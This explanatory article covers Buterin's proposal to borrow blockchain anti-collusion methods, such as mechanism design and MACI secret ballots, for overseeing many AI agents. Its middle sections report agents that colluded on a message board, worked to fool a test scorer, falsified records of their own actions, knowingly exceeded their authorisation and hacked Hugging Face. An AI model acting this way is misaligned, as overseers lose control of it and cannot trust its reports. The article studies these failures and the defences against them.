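# Vitalik Buterin's Proposal to Apply Blockchain Anti-Collusion Methods to AI Safety

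## What Buterin proposed in September 2026 and what prompted it

Vitalik Buterin is a programmer and essayist who co-founded Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep under fixed rules, with no single owner. On 14 September 2026, in a post on the social network X, Buterin argued that the methods blockchain communities use to stop participants from colluding could help with an AI safety problem, the risk that several powerful AI models work together to get around the people who oversee them. Collusion here means that some participants coordinate to benefit themselves in a way that defeats the purpose of the system.

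The post was a reply to Eric Drexler, who is best known as a pioneer of nanotechnology. Clark noted in *Import AI 441* (2026) that Drexler has also spent decades thinking about the arrival of superintelligence. Drexler had written about hidden cooperation in systems made up of many AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. His example was from July 2026, when hundreds of agents being tested internally by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, worked together to break into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

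Buterin came to AI safety from blockchain, and almost 90% of his net worth is in crypto, according to CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto*. His reputation extends well beyond that industry. In *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now*, Roberts (2023) recommended him to Fortune readers as a thinker on technology in general.

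### The post and its coverage

This account of Buterin's argument relies on press reports rather than the text of his post. The fullest report appeared in Turkish on the news site Haberler, under the title *Buterin'den yapay zeka güvenliği için kripto önerisi* ("Buterin's crypto proposal for AI safety"). An English account based on it is a paraphrase of a paraphrase, so its exact wording is weak evidence of what Buterin wrote.

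According to the Turkish report, Buterin saw a similarity between blockchain governance and systems of many AI agents, but with the human role reversed. In a blockchain, fixed rules govern people, whereas in AI safety, people and weaker models try to oversee stronger models. He argued that in both cases the participants can collude and make oversight ineffective. He based the argument on his 2020 essay about governance.

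The article then lists conditions that make it easier for models to develop joint behaviour that escapes human oversight: they share goals, communicate without limit, and remember their earlier dealings with one another. It also lists remedies, which are to use models that differ from each other, restrict communication, and set up separate monitors with the power to intervene. Neither list is attributed to anyone, so the points may be Buterin's, Drexler's, or the reporter's own summary of the exchange. Drexler has argued along very similar lines for years, so it would be rash to credit them to Buterin.

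Buterin offered designers a fairly abstract principle. He did not announce an Ethereum upgrade, a software product or a safety standard ready for use. According to the Turkish article, nobody has yet shown how the approach would work in a real system or how far it would stop strong models from evading oversight.

### What "crypto" means here

Buterin's subject was crypto governance, meaning the rules and votes by which a blockchain, or a project built on one, makes decisions. "Crypto" here refers to cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin and the industry around them, not to cryptography, the mathematics of secret codes and digital signatures. The reported proposal is therefore not a plan to encrypt AI models. A one-sentence Russian summary, МирТесен's *Виталик Бутерин увидел связь между криптоуправлением и безопасностью ИИ* ("Vitalik Buterin saw a link between crypto governance and AI safety"),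 is accurate on this point.

Two other statements by Buterin from the same months, both separate from his proposal of 14 September, add to the confusion. In September he also argued, in the exchange that CoinGape covered, that AI will come to favour defenders in computer security because it can prove a program secure as one proves a theorem. A later essay, which EconoTimes described in *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* on 5 December 2026, answers the writer Scott Alexander and concerns the danger of one laboratory gaining a decisive lead. It includes cryptographic checks alongside open access to models and international oversight. The 14 September proposal also has a place for encryption, but as support for a voting rule, since a secret ballot held on a public record needs some way to hide the votes.

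People who write the rules for blockchains have to plan for collusion, because nobody owns the record and there is no manager to appeal to if a large group abuses its position. On Ethereum and many other blockchains, participants called validators decide which new entries go into the record. Validators lock up a deposit for the right to confirm entries. They earn a modest payment for honest work and lose part or all of the deposit if they provably cheat. They are mostly strangers to each other, though one person may run many validators. If one validator cheats alone, the others reject the false entry, but a big enough coalition (a group that agrees to act together) can do real damage.

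They draw on the wider field of mechanism design, the study of how to set rules so that participants who pursue their own interests produce the result the designer wants. A textbook case is the sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth $100 to Ann, $90 to Ben and $50 to Carla. If Ann bids less than $100, she doesn't lower the price she would pay, but she risks losing the auction. The same holds for the others, so everyone bids what the painting is worth to them, Ann wins, and the seller receives $90.

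If the three bidders meet beforehand, Ben and Carla can agree to bid $10 each. Ann wins again but pays only $10, which leaves her $80 in savings to share with them. The auction's rules still work for each bidder individually, since nobody has a reason to regret their own bid, but they fail against the three as a group. Most of what blockchain designers know about collusion concerns this gap between rules that hold against individuals and rules that hold against coalitions. Buterin suggests that the people who oversee AI agents now face the same gap.

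### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform on which developers share AI models and datasets. In early July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its own models could hack, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is given a piece of software with a known weakness and must break in and bring back a string of data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible because the weakness does not let anyone in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that there were 898 tasks, 198 of which its models had never solved.

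OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, cut off from the internet and from all the others. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the main independent account of what happened instead. On 8 July OpenAI launched runs that came to include tens of thousands of agents. That evening one agent, stuck on an impossible task, left a request for help on OpenAI's internal systems where other agents could read it. Within a few hours more than 50 agents had found the improvised message board and sent over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July roughly 1,200 agents had used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

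The agents organised themselves without being assigned roles. One became a coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Wijk and colleagues found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point taken on work that traced back to it. Recipients often passed parts of their assignments on to other agents. Agents with identical tasks formed teams. Agents began using command words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to keep hundreds of participants from interfering with each other. OpenAI found that some agents specialised in looking for weaknesses and others in communication, and that they offered their expertise in exchange for help in other areas. The agents called themselves a "swarm" or a "collective".

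In the big joint projects, the agents were trying to fool the program that scored the test. They had worked out how to produce the flags within hours, but they expected the scorer to check that they had obtained each flag in the intended way. They put several days of effort into hiding the shortcut, including research into falsifying the records of their own actions. In roughly 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, agents had succeeded in falsifying these records in some places, always on a small scale. OpenAI's scorer never checked how the flags were obtained, so this work did not improve the agents' scores.

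The agents turned to Hugging Face to look for clues. By the afternoon of 11 July, the great majority of the agents then using the board were working on the attack, and about 60% of the messages and files concerned it. The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained some private data. The two accounts of their motive differ in emphasis. OpenAI names the search for ready-made solutions as a primary driver, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked and cared less about stealing answers. The second account seems better, because the agents already had a way to produce their flags, and OpenAI itself grants that speculation about the scorer led many of them to continue.

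Many agents recognized that they were exceeding what they were allowed to do. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", then decided to continue. A few objected or refused, but this did not stop the rest.

OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. It has since traced the first such message between agents to 12 May, during a training run, and one of its teams noticed message-board activity late that month. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the board or its implications, and the repair accidentally wiped the first board. The agents built a new one within days. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and two days later the company announced that its agents were responsible for the episode, which it has called a "warning shot".

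### Who investigated, and on what terms

OpenAI's technical report and an outside analysis both came out on 26 August. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts the report at 37 pages and the analysis at 91. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent six days on OpenAI's premises with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control.

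The terms of the investigation affect how reliable its findings are. OpenAI chose the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, and supplied the data. It could also remove non-public information from the text, although the investigators say that, apart from the places they flag, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and gave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The totals for messages and participants are the most reliable findings because they come from a copy of the board itself. Figures that depend on sorting messages by topic are less certain, as are any claims about motives.

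Platformer, a technology newsletter, pointed out that nothing required OpenAI to make this much public. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, was more critical, saying that OpenAI had demanded very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The commenter argued that the public needs the sort of access that American air-crash investigators get. Both points seem fair. The agents also took over parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which lay outside the agreed scope, and no outside party has published an assessment of that, as CBS News noted in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*.

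Ten days before Buterin's post, a different group of researchers, Sydney Von Arx and three co-authors, reported a second message board in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. They described about 18,000 posts that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had left on a small German wiki run by volunteers. While working on web-search tasks, the agents shared answers and ways around their restrictions. The researchers think these agents were a separate group from the one that attacked Hugging Face. The Turkish report on Buterin mentions both boards within a few lines, which makes them easy to confuse, but the figures of 1,200 and 700 agents apply only to the July attack.

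The second board makes it harder to dismiss the July events as a fluke of one badly built test, because the agents behaved in much the same way with different tasks and a different hiding place. Both cases involve the same company's agents, though. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models also reached outside networks during internal tests, but those incidents seem to have been smaller, based on CBS News's reporting.

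### Collusion, cooperation and other ways for agents to fail

Agents working together are not a problem in themselves. CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?* gives the example of a hospital, which could use a group of agents to retrieve patient records and coordinate admissions. *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, from Understanding AI, recounts OpenAI's announcement in September that 10,000 agents had jointly solved a famous mathematics problem in a few days.

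OpenAI trains some of its models to cooperate by placing them among other agents, giving them tools to send messages and encouraging them to reach objectives together. It believes that the unauthorised message boards grew out of this training, as models that had learned to cooperate where it was allowed went on to do so where it was not. If that is right, the mathematics result and the attack both relied on the same ability to cooperate, and a developer cannot remove that ability through training without losing the benefit.

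The two cases differ in the purpose of the system around the agents. OpenAI set up the mathematics project to pool effort. It set up the hacking test to find out what its models could do within the limits of an assigned task, and agents that pooled their efforts to fake a pass would have made the result worthless. The July events therefore count as collusion, even though the agents were trying to pass a test and had no evident plan against human oversight in general. The word does not imply ill will. Collusion.wiki uses it more loosely, for agents that cooperate to gain an advantage on their task in a way their developers did not intend, and that sense would also fit the July agents.

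By definition, the coordination is supposed to serve the participants, which fits awkwardly with what happened in July. The coordination was meant to serve the group as a whole, but Wijk and colleagues found agents running experiments that put their own task at risk to produce information for the others. In some exchanges, agents pressed one another to make such sacrifices. This should worry anyone who wants to borrow from mechanism design, which works by giving individuals a greater reward for betraying the group or behaving honestly. Ben and Carla would drop out of Ann's scheme for a large enough reward, but it is less clear what to offer an agent that is already giving up its own score for the collective.

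Researchers who study groups of AI agents usually distinguish collusion from miscoordination and conflict. Miscoordination happens when agents want the same thing but get in each other's way. This happened on the July board, where the coordinator complained of duplicated effort and one agent's constant status updates blocked another agent's queue despite requests to pause. Conflict happens when agents want different things and end up worse off for it, as when bargaining agents for two companies refuse to compromise and lose a deal both companies would have welcomed.

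Miscoordination and conflict are failures to cooperate, but colluding agents cooperate well, toward an end the system's designer did not want. The usual remedies for failed cooperation, such as a better communication channel, can therefore help a coalition as much as they help agents that keep getting in each other's way. Anyone who runs a large group of agents will want them to coordinate on the task but not against the people checking it, and the same messages may serve both purposes.

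### Where the parties stand

By mid-September some AI agents had plainly colluded, and the dispute had shifted to whether anyone can design systems in which they seldom do. Buterin thinks that blockchain designers have faced this problem with human participants and that some of what they learned will carry over to AI. Drexler holds that people can use even very capable AI systems without those systems colluding, provided that the systems differ from one another and that people control how they interact. Others, including the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, expect sufficiently capable systems to collude whatever the rules. They think such systems could conclude, without exchanging messages, that cooperation benefits them, and that copies of the same model would have little reason to betray each other.

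## Buterin's argument that AI oversight and blockchain governance share a problem

Buterin first compared the two fields in *Why Cryptoeconomics and X-Risk Researchers Should Listen to Each Other More* (2016), ten years before the attack on Hugging Face. He wrote it for two groups that had little contact. Cryptoeconomics uses payments, penalties and cryptography to get a network of strangers to behave. X-risk, short for existential risk, means threats to the survival of humanity, including advanced AI. Buterin claimed that both groups were working on the same problem of how to regulate "a very complex and very smart system" with a simple one that stays fixed once it exists.

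### A simple system in charge of a clever one

In the AI case, Buterin considered a single superintelligent system with a goal written by its designers. If the goal is to cure cancer, the system may conclude that killing everyone is the most reliable way to do it. If the designers rule out killing, it may freeze everyone instead. The goal is only a few fixed lines, and the system searching for ways to satisfy it is far more inventive than its designers.

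On a blockchain, a fixed algorithm has to reward validators for maintaining a single agreed record, while the validators are free to make any deal with one another. Buterin had a recent example of a simple system failing: the DAO, an investment fund that ran as software on Ethereum. Its developers had written a function meant only to let investors split off with their own share, but a few weeks before the essay someone used it to take other people's money.

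Buterin wrote that AI safety is about agents with an IQ of 150 trying to control agents with an IQ of 6,000, while cryptoeconomics is about agents with an IQ of 5 trying to control agents with an IQ of 150. The figures are rhetorical, since IQ ranks people against other people and 6,000 means nothing on that scale. But he has a fair point that blockchain designers have experience with less intelligent agents trying to control more intelligent ones.

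Most of the remedies he listed assume that the clever side will sometimes win, and they limit the damage. The DAO's rules put a long delay on every action, and Buterin credited the delay with making it possible to rescue the money. Some developers were giving a fund's curators enough power to save it from an attack but too little to do serious harm themselves. Others were exploring formal verification, which uses one program to prove facts about another, for example that a certain kind of action cannot happen in less than seven days.

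He also suggested that blockchain designers borrow an idea from AI safety. Agents that can read each other's source code can commit to favouring one another, and two of them could agree to pursue the average of their goals. Buterin liked this as a way for organisations that run on software to cooperate. AI agents could use the same method to commit to working together against an overseer, but the essay does not discuss collusion among AI systems because it considers only a single AI agent.

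### The mirror image

By 2026 the AI in question consisted of many agents, which gave the comparison a much stronger basis. The Turkish report *Buterin'den yapay zeka güvenliği için kripto önerisi* reverses the comparison, so that people govern rather than being governed, and the shared danger is collusion among the governed.

Most of the reasoning comes from Buterin's earlier essays. An overseer that is slower or less able than the systems it oversees cannot check everything they do, so it relies on them to check each other. Blockchain validators reject each other's false entries, and AI developers ask one model to review another's work. These checks work only while each participant decides independently. If enough of them agree to let something through, the overseer receives a clean report, which is worse than no report. A better rule may not fix this, because in many situations no outcome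 is safe from every possible coalition. The overseer therefore has to make coalitions harder to form, give their members reasons to doubt each other, and prepare to recover if one succeeds.

The two governing layers differ in speed. On a blockchain, the rules apply the moment a validator proposes an entry, so nobody can act before they take effect. People overseeing AI are slower than the agents they oversee. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues, 2025) describes AI agents that trade and coordinate too fast for direct human oversight. In July the agents took hours to start organising, while OpenAI's security monitoring took eleven days to raise an alarm. Buterin's delays from 2016 look useful here because they make the faster side wait for the slower one. But a delay in a blockchain's rules binds everyone because an entry counts only if it passes those rules,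 whereas an agent with a command line may find a way around the delay, as the agents in July found a way onto the internet.

The power to change the rules is also distributed differently. Blockchain rules are less fixed than the 2026 comparison suggests. In a governance essay included in his 2022 collection, *Proof of Stake*, Buterin described miners voting to adjust Ethereum's gas limit. Miners confirmed entries on Ethereum at the time, and the gas limit caps how much computation fits into each batch of entries. Larger changes need the agreement of individual users. The people governed by the rules can therefore change them, though the process is slow and public.

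AI agents have no such vote. A developer can change their instructions overnight, read their written reasoning, rerun the same situation a hundred times, or withdraw the model. A blockchain designer can do none of this to a validator, so the comparison leaves out a large advantage that AI developers have. But a developer's rules and records sit on computers that the agents may be able to reach. A validator who alters the rules on one machine achieves nothing, because everyone else's machines keep applying the old ones. An agent that gets into a company's only copy of a log can change what the overseer sees, and some of the July agents falsified records of their own actions on a small scale.

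### Why rules that work on individuals fail against groups

Buterin observed that two people can only gain from more coordination, but in a group of three, two can coordinate against the third. A LessWrong user excerpted the passages containing this observation in *Vitalik Buterin on Nathan Schneider on the limits*.

Blockchain designers encountered the problem of collusion early. Augur, a market on Ethereum where people bet on real events, needs someone to report how each event turned out. The Ethereum Foundation's *On Anti-Pre-Revelation Games* (2015) explains that everyone votes on the result and the system rewards those in the majority. A voter who expects the others to be honest does best by being honest too. But if more than half of the voters collude, they can report whatever they like and still be rewarded. An AI developer who scores several reviewing models by how well they agree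 with each other is using much the same scheme, so a colluding majority of the models could also be rewarded for false reports.

The voters may not even need to talk to each other. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a trick that Andrew Miller devised against such schemes. Suppose each voter earns $10 for being in the majority and nothing otherwise. An outsider promises $11 to anyone who votes for the false result, payable only if that result loses. Voting for the false result now earns $10 if it wins and $11 if it loses, while voting for the truth earns nothing or $10, respectively. Lying pays better whatever the others do, so everyone lies, the false result wins, and the outsider owes nothing. The trick works only if voters believe the promise and can show how they voted, which is one reason to keep ballots secret.

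Buterin's general explanation is the majority game, which he set out in "On Collusion", a 2019 essay also in the collection, and again in *Coordination, Good and Bad* (2020). Let Ann, Ben and Carla, the bidders from the auction, divide $100 by majority vote. They might begin with an equal split and go on like this:

| Round | Ann | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $33.3 | $33.3 | $33.3 |
| 2 | $50 | $50 | $0 |
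| 3 | $66.7 | $0 | $33.3 |
| 4 | $0 | $33.3 | $66.7 |

In round 2, Ann and Ben outvote Carla and share her money. Carla, who now has nothing to lose, offers Ann two thirds to change sides. That leaves Ben with nothing, so he makes Carla the same offer, and the process can continue indefinitely.

No other division would have prevented this. In any split, the person with the most holds at least $33.3, so the other two together hold at most $66.7. Those two are a majority, so they can vote themselves the whole $100 and divide the extra $33.3 or more so that both are better off.

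A division is stable in this sense if no group could do better by leaving it, and economists call the set of stable divisions the core. Here the core is empty. To keep every pair from leaving, a division must give each of the three pairs at least $100, or at least $300 in all. That total counts each player's share twice, so the three shares would have to add up to at least $150, but there is only $100 to divide.

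The usual test of stability suggests the opposite. An outcome is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing course alone. Suppose all three vote to give Ann everything. If either Ben or Carla switches their vote, the proposal still passes by two to one, so the division is a Nash equilibrium. But Ben and Carla could both gain by agreeing to vote for a different division. A designer who tests AI agents one at a time is running the weaker test, which doesn't check whether the agents could gain by coordinating.

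Buterin claimed that large classes of games have no stable outcome, not that every mechanism fails. Some systems are secure as long as no single actor controls too large a share. Bitcoin gives miners the right to add entries in proportion to their computing power, and in his 2019 essay Buterin puts the safe limit for a single actor at about 23% of the total, or up to 50% with clever engineering. Past the limit, protection tends to vanish all at once. Buterin (2015) pointed out in *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* that an attack by someone large enough to succeed costs the attacker nothing.

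Pacts in the majority game are also unstable. Ann and Ben's lasts only until Carla offers one of them a better deal. An overseer could hope that a coalition of AI agents would break up in the same way, but this depends on each player wanting a bigger share for themselves. If Ann, Ben and Carla all wanted the $100 to go to the same charity, they would always vote together, because a bigger share wouldn't tempt any of them away. The July agents that made sacrifices for the group behaved more like players with a shared goal than like rivals. For such agents, the game shows why a majority can overturn a rule, but it gives no reason to expect that majority to break up.

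### Fake crowds and cheap bribes

Buterin came to the subject in 2019 through a flaw in how several websites were trying to reward good writing with tokens, a form of digital money. On Bihu, a Chinese platform, users could give articles a fixed number of upvotes a day, and each upvote paid the writer in proportion to the voter's own holdings. Buterin worked out how to cheat a simplified version of this system. Suppose a user holds a million tokens and has ten upvotes a day, each of which pays a millionth of the user's holdings. The user can earn ten tokens a day by upvoting their own fake accounts. Once everyone does this, the system just pays users interest on their holdings and no longer rewards writing.

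Bihu seemed to have anticipated this and paid disproportionately more for articles with many votes. Buterin objected that such a rule favours the very rich, who can reach the higher rates alone, and gives everyone else a reason to sell their votes. A forum for Ethereum traders tried counting accounts instead of money, but people can buy accounts in bulk or run them from racks of phones.

He then argued that the problem extends beyond any one website, because a tool that helps scattered people act together will, without safeguards, also help people who are already coordinated. Suppose 10,000 readers each benefit slightly from someone's blog. Few will pay a full dollar for a small benefit to themselves, so to support the writer, each must be able to send, say, $1 at a personal cost of much less than $1, with a fund covering the rest. But an attacker with 10,000 fake accounts can then send dollars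 to himself at the same discount until the fund is empty. An attacker without fake accounts can pay 10,000 real users a cent each to press the button that sends him $1, spending $100 to collect $10,000.

This part of the argument applies fairly well to AI. A company that runs AI agents does not need passports or phone numbers to tell them apart, because it knows which model each agent runs on. But it can start a thousand agents from one model as easily as a fraudster opens a thousand accounts, and their thousand votes may amount to one opinion. Whatever rule it uses to combine its agents' judgements, the company has to ask how many separate judges it has.

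### Coordination worth keeping

In his 2020 essay, Buterin argues that the simplest defence, stopping participants from coordinating at all, would be a mistake. Coordination makes companies and countries possible, and it lets a people overthrow a dictator. Everyone working together is far better than everyone acting for themselves, but not every step towards that is an improvement, because a group that gets better at coordinating before everyone else does can use this against them.

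Buterin gave five examples of harmful coordination: citizens sacrificing themselves for Germany or Japan in the Second World War, a lobbyist bribing a politician, a voter selling a vote, sellers raising their prices together, and large miners combining more than half of a blockchain's computing power to attack it. In each case, the participants cooperate well but harm people outside the group. A voter who sells a vote, for example, bears only a small part of the harm from a bad policy but keeps the whole bribe, so a vote can sell for far less than the harm it helps to cause.

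Collusion is often impossible to recognise from a single action. Buterin imagined three sellers who would each charge between $5 and $10 if they acted independently, depending on their costs, and between $8 and $13 if they colluded. A seller charging $8.75 could be doing either. A law against charging more than $8 would punish honest sellers with high costs, so the law has to forbid the agreement rather than the price.

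People overseeing AI agents face the same ambiguity. An agent that asks another to pause may be preventing a clash over shared files or clearing the way for an attack. Unlike a competition authority, an overseer can also read the reasoning that the agents write down as they work. The value of this evidence depends on how honestly and completely the agents record why they act.

Buterin also wanted to preserve coordination because the victims of a coalition need it to fight back. Making all communication difficult would hinder these honest participants too. He concluded that designing social systems is largely a matter of deciding which groups can coordinate. One of his techniques is to divide functions among different types of participant, such as developers, miners and users, so that a coalition has to include more than one type. He admitted that none of his techniques is perfect.

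### What stands in the way of a harmful coalition

In 2016 Buterin called decentralisation the biggest lesson that blockchains had to offer, and justified it as protection against mistakes. If different teams build the parts of a system redundantly, a flaw that one team misses is less likely to get past the others. By 2020 he considered protection against technical failure a naive explanation of why decentralisation matters. He cited a photograph of a conference panel whose members together controlled about 90% of Bitcoin's computing power. Sharing a stage did not make their machines less reliable, but the photograph alarmed people because it showed how easily the members could talk to each other.

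The change matters for AI because a team of models may be excellent at catching each other's accidental mistakes and still offer no protection if the models collude to hide something.

Buterin argued that four barriers kept the miners from becoming a single company, even though they could communicate easily. One barrier is moral. Borrowing from the security writer Bruce Schneier, he noted that a lock or a warning sign also reminds people that they are about to do something wrong. Dividing control among many parties may have a similar effect, since taking it back requires openly breaking the arrangement. This barrier proved weak in July, when many agents knowingly overstepped their limits. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) describes an agent that justified continuing by pointing out that its peers were doing the same, and a norm that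 gives way once others break it does little to restrain a large group.

Negotiations can also fail if each company that a conspiracy needs holds out for a bigger share. AI agents working on similar tests have no money to divide, so they have less to negotiate over.

Counter-coordination means that participants outside the coalition organise against it. On a blockchain, they can fork, continuing the record under rules that remove the attackers. The dissenting agents in the Turkish report had nothing comparable. Some objected, blocked data or refused to send a deceptive email, but they had no authority to stop the test or bring in a person who could. That limitation was specific to the test, though, and a developer could give agents such authority.

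The last barrier is the risk of defection. Five companies that do not know each other well cannot be sure that one of them, or one of their employees, won't report the plan. Buterin thought this risk deters shameful projects much more than innocent ones, so the same group may find an innocent project easy and a shameful one nearly impossible. Ethereum's miners could readily agree to raise the gas limit, but that did not mean they could as easily agree to attack the network. An AI developer would likewise want agents that cooperate on a task but distrust each other over a cover-up. However, Buterin's reasoning relies on facts about companies, such as that their staff have consciences and that they have limited knowledge of their partners. Agents that run on the same model may know each other much better.

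Buterin argued that barriers alone are not enough, because coalitions can organise in too many ways for any passive rule to detect them all. He thought a system also needs ways to fight back against collusion and punish those responsible.

### Bribes and stakes

A fixed rule can't be bribed, though an attacker can exploit its flaws or pay the people under it. In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, Nathan Schneider, a media scholar who edited Buterin's book, contrasts rigid systems with people and machines that exercise judgement. Users can trust a rigid system to stick to its rules. Judgement is less predictable, but it allows for context and unclear cases. He thinks working governments always mix rigid rules with judgement.

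AI oversight relies heavily on judgement, so the overseer can be persuaded in a way that a blockchain's rules cannot. Buterin has made this point about projects that let an AI decide who gets funding. ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto* (2025) quotes his prediction that people would fill their applications with a jailbreak, meaning text that gets a model to ignore its instructions, followed by a demand for all the money. A weaker model that monitors a stronger one could face the same kind of attack, from a cleverer author than most grant applicants.

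Human overseers can be tempted too. At *From Asimov's Laws to Ethereum's Protocol*, a 2023 workshop that took its theme from Buterin's 2016 essay, Barry Whitehat proposed using blockchain methods to stop AI from bribing people to defect to its side. If people cannot prove what they did, an AI cannot tell whether its bribe worked. The two problems are therefore not exact mirror images. A designer of AI oversight has to worry not only about agreements among the governed but also about agreements between the governed and their overseers, which cannot arise where the overseer is a fixed rule.

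The comparison between AI oversight and blockchain governance is weakest on what participants stand to lose. In his 2020 essay, Buterin calls for "skin in the game", meaning that those who approve a bad decision should suffer more than those who opposed it. A validator's deposit works this way because its owner wants it back and will still be around when the penalty is imposed. Miners have something similar at risk, since a successful attack can ruin the value of their machines and the coins they earn.

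An AI agent typically owns nothing and may stop running when its task ends. A developer can penalise bad behaviour in training, but that changes how later copies of the model behave and takes nothing from the agent that misbehaved. If agents come to trade with one another, as Tomašev and colleagues expect, an agent might need money to finish its work, and it would then have something to lose until the work ended. The companies that run the agents already have money and a reason to protect it, so for now a deposit would suit the companies better than the agents.

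## How secret ballots and rewards for informers make collusion unreliable

Anyone who pays others to break a rule needs to know that they did it. In an ordinary election, voters mark their ballots alone, so a politician who hands out $10 notes outside the polling station can't tell who voted as agreed. Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018) gives two more reasons why vote markets usually fail: buying votes is generally a crime, and sellers have no guarantee of being paid.

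These obstacles mostly disappear on a blockchain. Voters use pseudonyms, which makes prosecution harder, and the record usually shows how each account voted. A smart contract, a blockchain program that carries out its terms automatically, can hold the bribe and release it on proof of the right vote. Hacking Distributed published a working example aimed at CarbonVote, a poll that weighted votes by how much of Ethereum's currency each voter held. Voters lock their coins in the contract, which votes yes with all of them and afterwards returns them with the bribe. Some businesses now offer such services to DAOs, organisations that run on blockchain software and decide by vote. DefiLlama names LobbyFi and Event Horizon among the main platforms.

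Buterin proposed software that recreates the privacy of the polling booth. People can still promise their votes to a briber, but they cannot prove that they kept the promise.

### What a bribe buys when nobody can check

Suppose Ann wants a grant for her project and offers $10 for each vote. Carla prefers another project, and voting for it is worth $2 to her, a small sum because one vote rarely decides anything. If Ann pays everyone she cannot catch cheating, Carla's choices are worth this much to her:

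| What Carla does | Ann can check | Ann cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for Ann's project | $10 | $10 |
| Votes for the other project and asks for the bribe anyway | $2 | $12 |

Carla will sell Ann her vote if Ann can check how she voted. Otherwise, Carla does better by taking the $10 and voting as she likes, as does anyone else who cares about the result. People who already planned to vote for Ann will also ask for $10.

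Ann may still hope that some sellers will vote as promised. If one in five does, each vote she gets costs her $50. If a vote is worth $15 to her, she loses money when fewer than two in three sellers keep their promise. Secrecy therefore makes bribery more expensive but not impossible.

This result depends on the $2. A voter who doesn't care who wins gains nothing by cheating Ann, and may deliver the vote because changing it is too much trouble. Hacking Distributed notes that people who don't normally vote may be ideal sellers. Secrecy makes it safe to betray a coalition, but only participants who want something different from the coalition have a reason to do it.

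### How MACI works

Buterin described his method in *Minimal anti-collusion infrastructure*, a 2019 proposal usually known as MACI. It can protect many kinds of vote, because it controls how people submit their choices and leaves the counting rule to the organiser. Each participant has a private key, a secret number used to sign messages, and a matching public key that lets others check the signatures. The process has four steps:

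1. Carla puts her public key on a register and pays a deposit. Whoever admits her should check that she is eligible and that she personally controls the private key.
2. She signs her vote, encrypts it so that only an operator, now called the coordinator, can read it, and posts it on the blockchain.
3. She can replace her key by sending another encrypted message, signed with the current key, that names a new one. From then on, any vote signed with the old key is void. Outsiders cannot tell a key change from a vote.
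4. When voting closes, the coordinator decrypts the messages, goes through them in order, ignores those with an outdated signature, and publishes the result with a zero-knowledge proof that the count is right.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The coordinator's software turns the whole count into a long series of equations and proves that it has numbers that satisfy all of them, without disclosing those numbers. Anyone can check the proof without learning how a particular person voted.

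If Carla sells her vote to Ann, she can point to her message on the blockchain and prove that it contains a signed vote for Ann's project. But she cannot prove that she hadn't already replaced her key, so Ann can't tell whether the vote counts. If Carla had replaced her key, that vote is void and her real choice is in a different message, signed with the new key.

Ann could demand Carla's private key itself. The two would then each try to replace it first, and Buterin gave Ann, the buyer, only an even chance of succeeding. Carla would also risk her deposit, because anyone who can sign with her private key can take the deposit and have her removed from the register.

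Readers soon found gaps in the proposal. The first person to send a message can show that no key change came before it, so she can vote, cancel her key and sell the vote with proof. The next person can do the same. A message from an unknown sender interrupts this sequence, but it can have voided at most one of the next two votes, so a briber who pays both sellers half price still gets at least one vote for the price of one. One reader suggested that everyone's software automatically replace their key as soon as voting opens. Another pointed out that Carla would reveal she had never replaced her original key if she later used it to withdraw her deposit in public.

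### The coordinator and the Dark DAO

The coordinator can read every vote. PSE's *State of Private Voting 2026*, a review by MACI's developers and the makers of a rival system, warns that a dishonest coordinator could tell a briber which bribed voters did not vote as agreed. The coordinator could also refuse to publish an unwelcome result, or lose the decryption key, leaving the vote with no result. Publishing a false result is much harder because the coordinator has to prove that the count is valid, as MACI's technical introduction explains.

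These guarantees depend on the code being correct. *ETHDam(n)*, by the MACI developer ctrlc03, describes a funding round in which a team member sent an invalid vote to test whether the system was still accepting messages. Its malformed key made the software divide by zero, so the coordinator could not produce the proof. Nobody can delete a message from the blockchain, so the team had to set up a new round and resubmit every vote except that one. The developers fixed a separate bug that could have let coordinators censor votes, which nobody should be able to do according to MACI's documentation.

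MACI's signatures rely on elliptic-curve cryptography, which a powerful quantum computer could break. Buterin warned in October 2026 that AI-driven mathematics might break it sooner, according to The Block's *'Don't rush anything'* (2026).

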